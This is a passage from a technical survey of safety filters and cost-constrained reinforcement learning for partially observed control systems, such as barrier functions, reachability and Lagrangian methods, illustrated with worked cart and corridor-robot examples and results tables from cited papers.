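Suppose the cart's estimated position is 1.2, its limit is 2, and the policy proposes a movement of 0.8. If the errors are bounded, the observer's estimate can be at most 0.4 too low and the wind can add at most 0.1. The safety filter therefore requires the movement u to satisfy 1.2 + u + 0.4 + 0.1 ≤ 2, and cuts it to 0.3. Suppose instead that the errors are normally distributed, the permitted risk is 1 percent, and the Kalman filter predicts the next position with a standard deviation of 0.08. The movement must then satisfy 1.2 + u + 2.33 × 0.08 ≤ 2, so the safety filter cuts it to 0.61 and would leave a proposal of 0.5 unchanged.

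Part of this gap comes from the observer. For a controller without one, the limit is |y + u| ≤ 1.7, which would permit actions up to u = 0.5 when the latest reading is y = 1.2.

Looking one step ahead is enough for the cart because it can move back. A single reading can raise the observer's estimate by up to 0.3, from 1.5 to 1.8, and the bounded filter then has to command −0.3. As long as the motor can deliver that, the filter always has a permitted action. A car may already be going too fast to stop, so looking one step ahead is not enough for it.

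### Always keeping a backup plan

In *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems*, Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2022) use predictive control to look further ahead. Their filter applies an action only if it has found a plan that begins with that action and ends in a safe state. It uses Köhler and colleagues' method to calculate error bounds during the run.

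1. Update the state estimate, calculate three bounds on its error and keep the smallest.
2. Search for a plan of N actions whose tube stays within the limits. The plan must end in a set from which a known controller can respect the limits forever. Among all such plans, choose the one whose first action is closest to the policy's proposal.
3. Carry out that first action.
4. If the search fails, search again with a horizon one step shorter than the last plan that worked. If searches keep failing, shorten the horizon each time, and switch to the known controller when no steps are left.

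The filter's objective depends only on the first action in its plan, whereas an ordinary predictive controller chooses the whole plan to reach a target. The system uses the rest of the filter's plan only if later searches fail.

Step 4 allows the designer to use a less demanding final set. The usual proof of recursive feasibility needs a set that the known controller never leaves. Brunke and colleagues require only that the known controller keeps the system within its limits once it reaches the set. A full-length search can therefore fail even when every error bound holds, but the remainder of the old plan is still valid.

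The system provably stays within its limits at every step if the first search succeeds, the initial error bound is correct, and the disturbances and sensor errors stay within their bounds. The observer must also be stable, meaning that the effect of an old estimation error fades at a known rate.

The example is a simulated mass on a nonlinear spring. The sensor measures only the position, which must stay within 0.85 of the centre, and each disturbance is at most 0.01. The mass starts at 0.79, moving outwards. An unfiltered sine-wave force pushes it past the limit immediately, while the filtered force keeps it inside for all 60 steps. The simulation uses the sine wave in place of a learned controller and starts from an exact state estimate, and the sensor error is only about 1 percent of the limit. The example therefore shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence of how well it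 handles noisy sensors.

### Keeping the margin from shrinking too fast

Solving a predictive control problem at every step can be too slow for a fast machine. A control barrier function replaces the plan with one inequality. The designer chooses a function h that is positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones, and the filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin h may shrink quickly while it is large, but must stop shrinking as it reaches zero. For many machines, the rate of change of h is linear in the action, so the filter solves a quadratic program with a single linear constraint.

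For a cart that moves continuously at speed u with no wind, if h = 2 − x and α(h) = h, the filter permits u ≤ 2 − x, which is 0.8 at position 1.2 and 0.1 at position 1.9. If the filter uses a position estimate that is always 0.4 too low, it permits u ≤ 2.4 − x, and a policy that keeps pushing forward brings the cart to 2.4, past the limit of 2.

Nanayakkara and colleagues correct for this by demanding more than the plain condition:

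rate of change of h ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y²,

where y measures how strongly the action affects h. For the cart, y is always 1, so the extra terms subtract γ₁ + γ₂ from the permitted speed. If this sum is 0.4, the cart with the bad estimate stops at exactly 2. If the error grows to 0.6, it stops at 2.2, so the failure is gradual.

The designer can build this filter without knowing how large the estimation error is, but needs the error bound to find out whether the original limit holds or only a wider one. For the cart, choosing γ₁ + γ₂ is the same as choosing a fixed margin and finding out later whether it was large enough. If the estimate turns out to be perfect, the cart stops at 1.6.

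In one simulation, a wheeled robot has to stay in a corridor while following a path that goes outside it. The simulated estimate always places the robot further inside the safe region than it is. With the plain condition, the robot left the corridor at an error level of 0.1. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 2 and the same error, it stayed so close to the middle that it barely followed the path. Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can also reduce robustness, because they make the filter react sharply to small changes in the estimate, which amplifies the estimation error.

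An earlier variant, the measurement-robust barrier function, puts a known error bound into the inequality. If the bound is too large, such a function may not exist. Nanayakkara and colleagues compare this filter with their own on a one-dimensional system that starts slightly outside its safe set. Beyond a certain estimation error, the state grew without limit under the older filter but stayed bounded under theirs.

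Their existence result assumes that the machine can carry out an action of any size. In practice, the inequality may require more braking than the brakes can deliver. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) combines the barrier with a backup controller that stays within the action limits. The designer supplies a small set in which the backup controller can keep the machine, such as a region around a standstill. During the run, the filter simulates the backup controller from the current estimate and surrounds the simulated path with an envelope that contains the true path. It permits actions that keep this envelope safe and the small set within reach.

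This construction ensures that a permitted action always exists, which a barrier function alone cannot guarantee under input limits. Van Wijk and colleagues assume bounded sensor noise and a known bound on the estimation error, and they leave out disturbances such as wind.

### Barriers written over the belief

If the estimation error is unbounded, no barrier condition on the estimate can guarantee safety with certainty. Zhao, Cai and Yin (2026), in *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints*, apply such a condition to a Kalman estimate and limit the probability of failure over a whole run. They bound this probability by adding the probability that the estimate leaves a reduced safe set to the probability that the estimation error ever exceeds the margin between that set and the original.

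The calculated failure probability can be much higher than the true one. The barrier function h must have a maximum M, and from a start with margin h₀ the calculated probability is never below 1 − h₀/M. With h = 4 − x² for the cart, a start at x = 1.2 gives at least 0.36, even if the cart almost never fails under the controller. A function that is nearly flat over the middle of the range could give a lower value.

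In 2023, Vahs, Pek and Tumova proposed belief control barrier functions, which take the whole belief as input instead of a single state estimate. For a round obstacle, one such function is the estimated distance to the obstacle's edge minus a chosen number of standard deviations in that direction. The filter limits the risk at each moment, but not over the whole run.

Vahs and colleagues' 2026 controller extends the idea to particle beliefs and whole time intervals. Its safety filter does the following many times between readings.

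1. Move every particle forward through the model with its own random disturbance, and record the smallest safety margin the particle has had since the last reading.
2. Rank the particles by that smallest margin.
3. For N particles and a permitted risk δ, keep the best (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Find the action closest to the proposal that satisfies the barrier condition for every particle kept.

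With 8,000 particles and δ = 0.1, the filter protects 7,201 particles and leaves out the other 799. If the true state is like one more particle drawn from the same belief, conformal prediction guarantees that it stays safe until the next reading with probability at least 1 − δ.

Over M intervals, the guaranteed probability of safety is (1 − δ)ᴹ. A ten-second run with five readings per second has 50 intervals, so the guaranteed probability is 0.61 for δ = 0.01 and only 0.005 for δ = 0.1. To guarantee 99 percent safety over the run, the designer needs δ = 1 − 0.99^(1/50), or about 0.0002, and at least about 5,000 particles. The formula printed in the paper uses the permitted risk, 0.01, in place of the required probability of safety, 0.99, which would give δ ≈ 0.088.

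The proof makes strong assumptions. It requires the particles to be independent samples from the true belief, which a resampling particle filter achieves only approximately. It also requires that a sensor reading never turn a belief that passes the test into one that fails it, and that the quadratic program always have a solution. In addition, the safety filter chooses the action to protect these particular particles, so the true state can't be treated exactly as one more sample. This effect is probably small with thousands of particles and a two-dimensional action.

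The complete controller has two other parts. A simple goal controller steers the average particle towards the goal. An information-gathering controller, trained by reinforcement learning, changes the goal controller's action to narrow the belief over time. Vahs and colleagues tested the parts separately in two simulated tasks. In a version of LightDark, the sensor works best at the edge of the unsafe region. In the antenna task, the robot measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives percentages of 100 runs.

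| Controller | LightDark: reached goal / stayed safe / both | Antenna: reached goal / stayed safe / both |
|---|---|---|
| Goal controller | 51 / 100 / 51 | 53 / 37 / 33 |
| Goal controller and filter | 51 / 100 / 51 | 5 / 98 / 5 |
| Goal controller and information gathering | 100 / 3 / 3 | 97 / 41 / 40 |
| All three | 99 / 100 / 99 | 95 / 98 / 95 |
| Best tree-search planner | 66 / 79 / 56 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

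In the antenna task, the robot with only the filter added stayed safe but almost always got stuck, because it never learned its position well enough to pass the unsafe region. With information gathering alone, the LightDark robot entered the unsafe region in 97 percent of runs, because the readings are best there. The comparison with the planners is less informative, because the planners limit an average cost and Vahs and colleagues gave them rewards and costs based on distance.

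The full controller can also get stuck. In a third task, the robot finds its position by bumping into walls. In one run, a bump split the belief into two clusters, and the goal controller kept proposing a direction that would have taken one of them through the unsafe region. The filter blocked it, and the robot stood still until time ran out. Switching to the most informative direction after one second without progress freed the robot, though Vahs and colleagues do not prove that this always works.

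The controller also ran on a platform that floats on air bearings, as a model of a spacecraft that has lost its cameras. It detected impacts with the walls, used them to narrow down its estimated position, and passed through a narrow corridor to its goal. The filter ran 50 times a second with 8,000 particles. The platform still received its velocity from a motion-capture system, with added noise.

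### Reachability over the estimate and its uncertainty

How well a barrier filter works depends on the function h that the designer supplies. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes such a function. For every state, it finds the value V, which is the system's smallest future margin from failure when the controller acts to maximize that margin and the disturbance acts to minimize it. States with V ≤ 0 are unsafe because the disturbance can force a failure from them. The filter leaves the policy alone while V is clearly positive and replaces the policy's action with the one that best avoids failure when V gets close to zero.

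Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, give two reasons why this fails if the filter looks up V at the estimated state. The true state may already be in the unsafe set when the filter reacts. The estimation error also changes as new readings arrive, so a margin that covers it now may not cover it a moment later. They therefore compute V over the estimate and its covariance together, with two changes to the standard calculation:

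- They enlarge the failure set by κ standard deviations of the position error, measured in the direction where the error is largest.
- They treat the difference between each reading and its prediction as a second opponent, which may take any value up to κ of its own standard deviations.

With κ = 2.33, the estimate in the cart example must stay below 2 − 2.33 × 0.062 = 1.855. The next reading can move the estimate by at most 2.33 × 0.05 = 0.117, so from an estimate of 1.2 the filter allows a movement of about 0.54. The simple 99 percent filter allowed 0.61. That movement keeps the average risk at 1 percent, but the next estimate exceeds 1.855 about one time in five.

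Paudel and Borquez prove that at any moment when V is positive, a system with a two-dimensional position is outside the failure set with probability at least 1 − e^(−κ²/2), which is 0.989 for κ = 3 and 0.865 for κ = 2. The bound applies to each moment separately, and they leave a guarantee for the whole run to later work.

The theorem assumes that position errors are normally distributed and that the estimator reports their true covariance or an upper bound on it. If the true standard deviations are twice the reported ones, κ = 3 has the effect of κ = 1.5, and the guaranteed probability falls from 0.989 to 0.675.

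They tested the filter in three simulations, one per column of the table. In the first, a vehicle tries to escape a worst-case pursuer. In the second, a quadrotor passes an obstacle in worst-case wind. In the third, a car never measures its heading, and its position readings become less accurate as it drives away from a beacon. The table gives collision rates in percent with κ = 3, over 7,500 runs for the pursuit (with a starting variance of 0.025) and 2,000 for each of the others.

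| Filter | Pursuit | Quadrotor | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Reachability at the bare estimate | 26.9 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Same, with a margin for typical uncertainty | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Same, with a margin for the largest uncertainty | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief barrier | 5.2 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Estimation-aware reachability | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The new filter's advantage is clearest in the pursuit, but it intervened in 99 percent of runs there. Only 28 percent would have ended in a collision without any filter. The runs also started just outside the new filter's own unsafe set, in states that its calculation certifies as safe.

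For the other two systems, a large constant margin was just as safe but, as Paudel and Borquez point out, more cautious. The car's filter acted in 49 percent of time steps with the constant margin and 29 percent with the new method. For the quadrotor, however, lowering the constant margin removes much of the difference. With κ = 2, the constant margin still produced no collisions, and the quadrotor cleared the obstacle by an average of 0.52 metres, compared with 0.49 metres for the new filter with κ = 3. The filter with the constant margin corrected the controls about 18 percent more.

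The car has three state variables, but its belief has nine once the covariance is included. That is too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez train a neural network to approximate V. On a part of the pursuit problem that a grid can solve, the network marked between 4 and 9 percent of the unsafe set as safe. The theorem is about the exact V, so it doesn't cover these errors.

### Filters on a learned state

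Position and speed are not enough to describe some hazards, such as a liquid about to spill. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, run the reachability calculation inside a world model. This neural network compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and is trained to predict how each action changes those numbers. A classifier identifies which latent states count as failures. In one experiment the latent state has 544 numbers, so they can only approximate V.

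The model's predictions matter as much as its estimate of the current state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that, in a situation unlike its training data, predicted that the robot would go straight from the edge of failure to a safe state. A filter that relies on such predictions is too optimistic where data are scarce. The paper proposes training several predictors and treating a latent state as unsafe if they disagree about it.

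Predictors trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) therefore compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces from the next observation. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent differences into a set of plausible latent states, and the filter uses the lowest value of V in that set. The filter is therefore more cautious when recent predictions have been less accurate.

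### Hazards that the estimate leaves out

None of these filters can respond to a danger that does not affect its estimate. As with predictive control, a slow drift in the sensor can carry the cart past its limit while the filter still calculates a risk of 1 percent.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) examines the same problem with a camera. In its simulated task, a wheeled robot must not overheat on a hot plate. A colour camera doesn't show heat, and the robot looks burnt only after it has left the plate. The filter trained on colour images learned to stop the robot on the plate, where it kept heating but didn't look burnt. A filter that also had infrared images made the robot accelerate off the plate. Infrared also improved the model's classification of safe and unsafe states and reduced its false alarms.

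Comparing predictions with observations would not reveal this fault while the robot is standing on the plate, because the model predicts an undamaged robot and the colour camera shows one.

The encoder can also discard a hazard that the camera shows. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) tests this with a ball and a block. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity directly, but the block appears only in the images. The study compares three latent states: the one the planner uses, one from the same model when it is also trained to predict safety labels, and a separate one made for the filter. It divides each latent space into cells and checks which cells contain both safe and hazardous moves. Almost every safe move shared a cell with a hazardous one in the planner's latent state and the jointly trained one, compared with fewer than half in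 the separate one.

The filter cannot distinguish between moves that share a cell, so it has to permit them all or block them all. The study calibrates all three filters to miss the same small fraction of hazards, and at that setting a filter on the planner's latent state has to block many safe moves. Adding safety labels to the planner's training did not solve this. The separate encoder did better because it kept the block.

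## Learning a constrained policy without a model

Most of the methods so far start from a model, even if only a list of possible transitions or a bound on the errors. Without one, a designer cannot compute a winning region or a tube, and the agent cannot update a belief. If something, such as a bumper that registers contact, reports a cost after each step, the agent can still learn from experience to keep its average cost within a limit. To do this, it uses some memory of the past and a penalty on violations that rises or falls with the costs it incurs.

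### A price on violations

Let V_r(π) and V_c(π) be the expected discounted totals of reward and cost under policy π, and let d be the limit on cost. The Lagrangian moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. The learner looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier that minimises it, by alternating two updates:

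1. Hold λ fixed and improve the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with r − λc as the reward.
2. Hold the policy fixed, estimate its cost from recorded runs, and set λ to max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

*CSPO* describes this scheme as the basis of many safe reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO-Lag, which adds a multiplier to the standard algorithm PPO.

Neither update uses transition probabilities. When the state is hidden, however, no price can make up for a memory that drops something important.

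### The last few steps as the state

The simplest memory is a window of recent steps. Zaccaria and colleagues keep the last l actions and the l + 1 observations around them, and treat

g = (oₜ₋ₗ, aₜ₋ₗ, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

as the state of an ordinary constrained MDP. They bound the resulting error by comparing two beliefs, one computed from the full history and one computed from the window alone, as if the run had begun when the window did.

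Their key assumption is that old evidence fades. Take any two histories and add the same action and observation to both. The distance between the two beliefs must then shrink by a factor of at least 1 − κ, for some κ between 0 and 1. (The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so it runs from 0 to 1.) After l shared steps, the two beliefs are at most (1 − κ)ˡ apart. The bound on the total cost follows in three steps:

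1. The cost of one step lies between 0 and 1, so the two beliefs give expected costs that differ by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ.
2. The probabilities they give for the next observation also differ by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ in total. The cost still to come is at most 1/(1 − γ), so this adds an error of at most 2γ(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ).
3. The two errors sum to 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ). The same error can arise again at every later step, discounted by γ each time, which multiplies the sum by 1/(1 − γ).

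The cost of any window policy in the real environment therefore differs from its cost in the window model by at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)².

The same bound holds for reward. With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.5, the bound is 200 × 0.5ˡ, where the total cost can range from 0 to 10. The last column of the table gives the number of possible windows with five observations and four actions.

| Window length l | Error bound δ(l) | Possible windows |
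|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5 | 800,000 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 16 million |
| 8 | 0.78 | 128 billion |
| 10 | 0.20 | 51 trillion |

At l = 4, the bound exceeds the full range of the quantity it bounds. If l is large enough for the bound to be useful, a table with one entry per window is far too large to store.

Because the window model can understate the cost by δ(l), the learner has to aim for d − δ(l) instead of the true limit d. If d is 1, the target is 0.80 at l = 10. At l = 5 the target would be negative, which is impossible. For the lower target to be achievable, some policy must have a true cost more than 2δ(l) below d, because the target is δ(l) below d and the window model may overstate that policy's cost by another δ(l).

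### What the theorem bounds

Zaccaria and colleagues bound the average shortfall in reward and the average excess cost over the K policies that the learner produces in K rounds of the two updates. Each bound is the sum of the window error, the error in estimating each policy's value, and a term proportional to 1/√K. More data reduces the last two terms but not the window error. To halve the sum of those two terms, the learner needs roughly 16 times as many steps of experience.

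In this kind of average, a policy that exceeds the limit by 0.5 cancels out one that is under it by 0.5. Zaccaria and colleagues state that the guarantee covers neither individual rounds nor the final policy. To use the guarantee as it stands, a designer has to store all K policies and draw one at random for each run, knowing that some runs will be riskier than the limit, as with the corridor robot's coin toss. For visible states, *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) analyses the last policy instead. It adds small regularising terms to the Lagrangian, and the solution of the altered problem misses each limit by a regularisation weight times the multiplier.

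### The gridworld test

Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 by 7 grid. The agent has to reach a goal on the far side and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. It observes only one of five signals (safe, edge, near-hazard, unsafe or goal), not its position, and 10 percent of the time the signal is random. Thirty percent of its moves go in a random direction. The discount factor is 0.9 and the limit on total cost is 0.692. The table gives averages over the policies from 10,000 rounds.

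| Policy | Reward | Cost (limit 0.692) |
|---|---|---|
| Window, l = 0 | 1.60 | 1.37 |
| Window, l = 1 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Window, l = 2 | 2.75 | 1.02 |
| Window, l = 3 | 3.18 | 0.99 |
| Window, l = 4 | 3.33 | 0.93 |
| Planner with the model and the full belief | 3.43 | 0.68 |
| Planner that sees the position | 4.16 | 0.69 |

A longer memory improved both columns, but every window policy exceeded the limit, by a third even at l = 4. The learner used the limit itself, 0.692, as its target, because the correct lower target depends on the rate κ, which is unknown for this grid. The averages also include the earliest policies, the first of which moves at random. In further runs at l = 3, Zaccaria and colleagues lowered the target to as little as 0.336, which reduced both the cost and the reward.

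In these main experiments, the algorithm calculated each policy's value exactly from the window model, which isolates the effect of the window. Another version learned the values from experience and was generally less accurate. It used 64 runs of 100 steps per round, or 64 million steps over 10,000 rounds.

### Evidence that never fades

In the corridors, the pit never moves, so an old reading counts as much as a new one and the fading assumption fails. Suppose one robot has had three more "right" readings than "left", and another has had two more. Their probabilities of a pit on the left are 0.0014 and 0.0122, a distance of 0.011. If both then read "left", the probabilities rise to 0.0122 and 0.100, and the distance grows eightfold to 0.088, so no κ above zero can satisfy the assumption.

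If a robot with a window of ten steps makes a perfect inspection of the corridors, it loses the result after ten more steps and must rely on its noisy readings again.

If the pit changed sides with probability 0.2 at every step, the assumption would hold for looking, with κ of about 0.2, but even an endless series of agreeing readings would leave a 3 percent chance that they were wrong. This example is consistent with a sufficient condition that Zaccaria and colleagues mention from earlier work, which is that the state mixes quickly compared with how much the observations reveal. Many hazards do not mix at all, such as a crack in a wheel or a patient's lasting, unusual sensitivity to insulin.

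### Memories that learn what to keep

The corridor robot needs only one number, the lead of one side over the other, rather than a long window, and a learned memory could find it. A recurrent neural network carries a list of numbers from step to step and learns how to update them. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) notes that the fixed size of this list limits how much information it can carry. In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026), agents with and without recurrence did about equally well at simulated dosing when they saw the patient's full state, but the recurrent agents did much better when observations were noisy and incomplete. That task had no cost limit, so the results show the value of memory only for performance.

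One way to train a memory is to make it predict. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Tensor Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaces the belief with a predictive state, the probabilities of future observations given future actions. In the corridors, if b is the probability that the pit is on the left, the next reading is "left" with probability 0.1 + 0.8b. An agent that predicts this probability correctly can therefore recover b, even if it has no concept of a pit. Cheng and colleagues limit the expected cost over the next few steps, up to a small tolerance, and show that the data required grow only polynomially. They have to assume that the observations carry enough information to recover the distribution over hidden states, as they do in the corridors.

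In *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) used this idea to build Safe SLAC, a cost-limited agent that works from camera images. The agent compresses its history into a latent state of 232 numbers, which it learns by predicting the next image, the next reward and whether a cost will occur. A reward critic and a safety critic estimate the discounted future reward and cost, and the policy maximises the reward estimate minus λ times the cost estimate.

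Hogewind and colleagues adjust λ after each training episode using the cost that the agent actually incurred. Setting λ from the safety critic's estimates failed because the critic's bias alone kept the agent from learning a safe policy in these tasks.

They tested the agent on six simulated navigation tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, with a budget of 25 units of cost per episode. According to *SB-TRPO* (2025), the navigation tasks in the later Safety Gymnasium benchmark assign costs for touching or displacing hazards and for leaving safe regions. A "safe" agent in these results may still cause such events, as long as their average number is tolerable.

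Safe SLAC came within the budget on nearly all six tasks. It often earned more reward than LAMBDA, an earlier agent that samples several possible models and trains on the worst predicted cost. On a task with a four-legged robot, Safe SLAC went slightly over budget until Hogewind and colleagues tripled the step size for λ, which also lowered the reward. On a box-pushing task, it stayed safe but made little progress, because the box blocks the camera and the agent must rely entirely on memory.

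Later agents use larger world models, and some also use information that is available only in training. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in a simulator, where the critics and the predictors of reward and cost receive the true state. The policy receives only observations, so it can run without the simulator. The paper reports 136 percent better performance with 28 percent more training time.

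Huang and colleagues also use a theorem to argue that agents without the extra information underestimate risk. The theorem compares the highest values achievable with and without seeing the state, for cost as well as reward, but a safe agent should minimise cost. In the corridors, a robot that could see the pit could reduce its risk to zero, so a critic that assumed the pit was visible would understate the risk for a robot that cannot see it. The case for the design therefore rests on the experiments.

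The multiplier remains a weak point in newer comparisons. *RECREG* (2026) compares an augmented Lagrangian with two shielding methods on three Safety Gym tasks. The Lagrangian agent earned more reward but had more trouble reducing violations. The paper suggests this was probably because its penalty kept fluctuating.

### Judging each action by its predicted risk

Liu and colleagues do without an adjustable multiplier. Their controller summarises the last eight steps and, for each available action a, predicts the risk ρ(a) of a violation in the near future. It also has five critics that estimate the action's long-run value. If the highest of the five estimates is Q⁺ and the lowest is Q⁻, the controller uses

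Q(a) = (1 − ρ(a)) Q⁺(a) + ρ(a) Q⁻(a).

Suppose the Q estimates for an insulin dose range from 2 to 10. The dose gets a Q of 9.6 if its predicted risk is 0.05, and 8 if the risk is 0.25. The controller picks the action with the highest Q among those with a predicted risk of at most 0.25. If no action meets that limit, it takes the one with the lowest risk. Training also subtracts a fixed penalty for predicted risk from the reward.

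The formula adds caution only when the critics disagree. If all five give a dose a value of 10, the formula leaves that value at 10 whatever the risk, and only the cut-off and the training penalty restrain the controller.

On ten simulated adult patients over 14 days, risk gating kept glucose in the target range 82.0 percent of the time, compared with 80.4 percent for a conventional feedback controller, 77.3 percent for plain PPO and 74.4 percent for a POMDP planner. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients, which was 12 to 19 percentage points. Glucose was dangerously low 4.2 percent of the time under risk gating and 2.2 percent under plain PPO, which has no safety mechanism, although glucose was too high more often under PPO. The clearest gain was in computing time, with risk gating taking 144 seconds and the planner 1,351.

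In 98 percent of steps, the predicted risk fell on the same side of the cut-off as the risk calculated later from the actual next reading. The later calculation uses the controller's own risk formula, so the comparison tests the glucose forecast but not whether the formula measures harm. The predicted risk was above 0.25 in 48 percent of steps. If these are the risks of the actions the controller took, it was falling back on the least risky action almost half the time.

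The same controller also ran on two navigation tasks, where the usual cost limit is 25. CPO and PCPO, in the table below, build the limit into each policy update instead of using a multiplier.

| Method | Goal task: reward / cost | Circle task: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 11.4 / 110 | 25.2 / 278 |
| PPO-Lag | 8.1 / 90 | 23.1 / 265 |
| CPO | −0.1 / 26 | 4.2 / 61 |
| PCPO | −0.7 / 6 | 3.1 / 52 |
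| Risk gating | 5.4 / 37 | 10.9 / 106 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that risk gating earned the most reward per unit of cost, but its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 by 48 percent on the goal task and more than fourfold on the circle task. PCPO was the only method to stay within the limit on either task. It did so on the goal task, where it ended with a negative reward.

### Safe after training, or during it

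Carr and colleagues define training as safe when every policy the agent uses while learning satisfies the safety condition. A Lagrangian learner aims to satisfy its constraint with its final policy or on average. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives guarantees on cumulative violation but warns that they do not imply safety in each episode during learning.

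The update rule for the multiplier shows why. Suppose the corridor robot is penalized 1 for each look and λ for each fall, with λ starting at 0 and a limit of 0.05 falls per run. After each run, λ rises by 0.95η if the robot fell and drops by 0.05η if it didn't. Waiting for a lead of two becomes worthwhile only when λ reaches about 16.4. With η = 0.1, that takes at least 173 falls, and more in practice because safe runs lower λ. At first, λ is so low that the robot enters without looking. Once λ passes 2.5, the robot enters after one reading, and λ then climbs slowly. Even if the robot always follows the best rule for the current λ, it falls about 306 times in 2,800 runs before it starts to wait for a lead of two.

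A larger step size doesn't solve the problem. With η = 20, one fall raises the multiplier to 19, but each safe run then lowers it by 1, and after three safe runs the robot again enters after a single reading.

Starting with a large Lagrange multiplier does not guarantee safety during learning. The multiplier scales an estimate of harm, and an agent that has never fallen has no data from which to estimate the harm of falling. Suppose a robot has never pressed a certain button, which is the only way to finish the task in one version of its environment and destroys the robot in another. Both versions produce the same history until the robot presses the button, so until then it must behave the same way in both. A robot that never presses the button never finishes the task in the first version, and one that presses it with some probability is destroyed with that probability in the second.

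The learning methods described above allow such failures during training. Safe SLAC begins with 60,000 steps of random actions, and Zaccaria and colleagues start from a random policy with λ = 0. These failures harm nobody in a simulator, but a simulator is a model, so the trained policy's safety on the real machine again depends on that model's accuracy.

### Starting with partial knowledge

An agent can be safe from its first step only if it has prior knowledge that rules out fatal actions. A belief-support shield prevented every violation during training because its designer had listed the possible transitions, though the agent still had to learn the rewards.

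Experience from related tasks is a weaker kind of prior knowledge. *Enhance Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Doan, Le and Ta, 2025) pre-trains a critic on similar grids with lava and uses it to replace dangerous exploratory actions. The earlier method it builds on treats any action with a below-average value as unsafe, even with no lava nearby, which can trap the agent in a safe corner. Doan and colleagues therefore apply the critic only when the current image resembles a stored set of dangerous ones. Violations can still happen, because the agent adds to this set by getting into danger and applies the check only with a certain probability. The agents in the experiments also saw the whole grid.

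Knowledge of the physics can give an actual guarantee. Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems*, consider machines that follow

rate of change of x = f(x) + g(x)u,

where the sensors measure only part of x. The designer knows g, which describes how actions affect the machine, but not the drift f, which describes how it moves by itself. While the machine runs, one neural network learns f to improve the state estimate, and a second learning process improves the controller. A barrier filter then corrects each action so that it is safe for every state within a distance ε of the estimate.

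The filter needs only a bound on how fast the drift f can reduce the safety margin. Suppose the cart's position estimate is 1.2 with an error of at most 0.4, and an unknown drift pushes it at a speed of at most 0.3. With the barrier condition from the earlier example, the filter permits a speed of up to 2 − 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. This limit holds however little the controller has learned.

The proof appears circular because the bound on the estimation error is valid only while the machine stays in a known region, and the filter relies on that bound to keep it there. Ogri and colleagues avoid this with a control law that confines the machine to a larger region whatever the error bound is. They calculate the bound, ε, for the larger region and use it in the filter to keep the machine within the smaller, safe one.

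The guarantee assumes noise-free sensors, no outside disturbances, and no limit on the size of the machine's actions. The initial estimate must be within ε of the truth, and the data must be varied enough for the observer to learn from. Ogri and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. Their filter uses bounds that the designer fixes beforehand, so learning more about the drift improves the controller but doesn't make the filter less strict.

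## When the sensor model itself is uncertain

A planner or filter that limits risk requires an estimate of how often its sensor is wrong. The corridor robot's sensor model treats 90 percent of readings as correct, which gives a calculated risk of 0.012 at a lead of two. If only 70 percent are correct, the risk is 1 / (1 + (0.7/0.3)²) = 0.155, about thirteen times as high.

The robot can't detect this during a single crossing, because two agreeing readings look the same whatever the sensor's accuracy. Over many crossings it could detect it, since the first two readings would disagree 42 percent of the time instead of 18, but it may fall several times before then.

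| Sensor accuracy | Risk at a lead of two | Risk at a lead of three | Risk at a lead of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.033 |
| 0.80 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.0014 | 0.0002 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

Suppose the designer knows only that the sensor's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.95. The worst-case risk is then 0.059 at a lead of two and 0.015 at a lead of three, so a robot with a risk limit of 0.05 has to wait for a lead of three. If the accuracy is in fact 0.90, the robot takes an average of 1.3 more looks per crossing than it needs. A support shield doesn't depend on the accuracy, but it never allows this robot to enter.

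### From test data to a set of beliefs

The interval shield of Scarbro and Mangal uses probabilities that the designer need not know exactly. It assumes that the system's movements are known and estimates the sensor's error rates from readings labelled with the true state. The sensor is typically a camera with a neural network that turns each image into one of a finite number of observations. The method has five steps.

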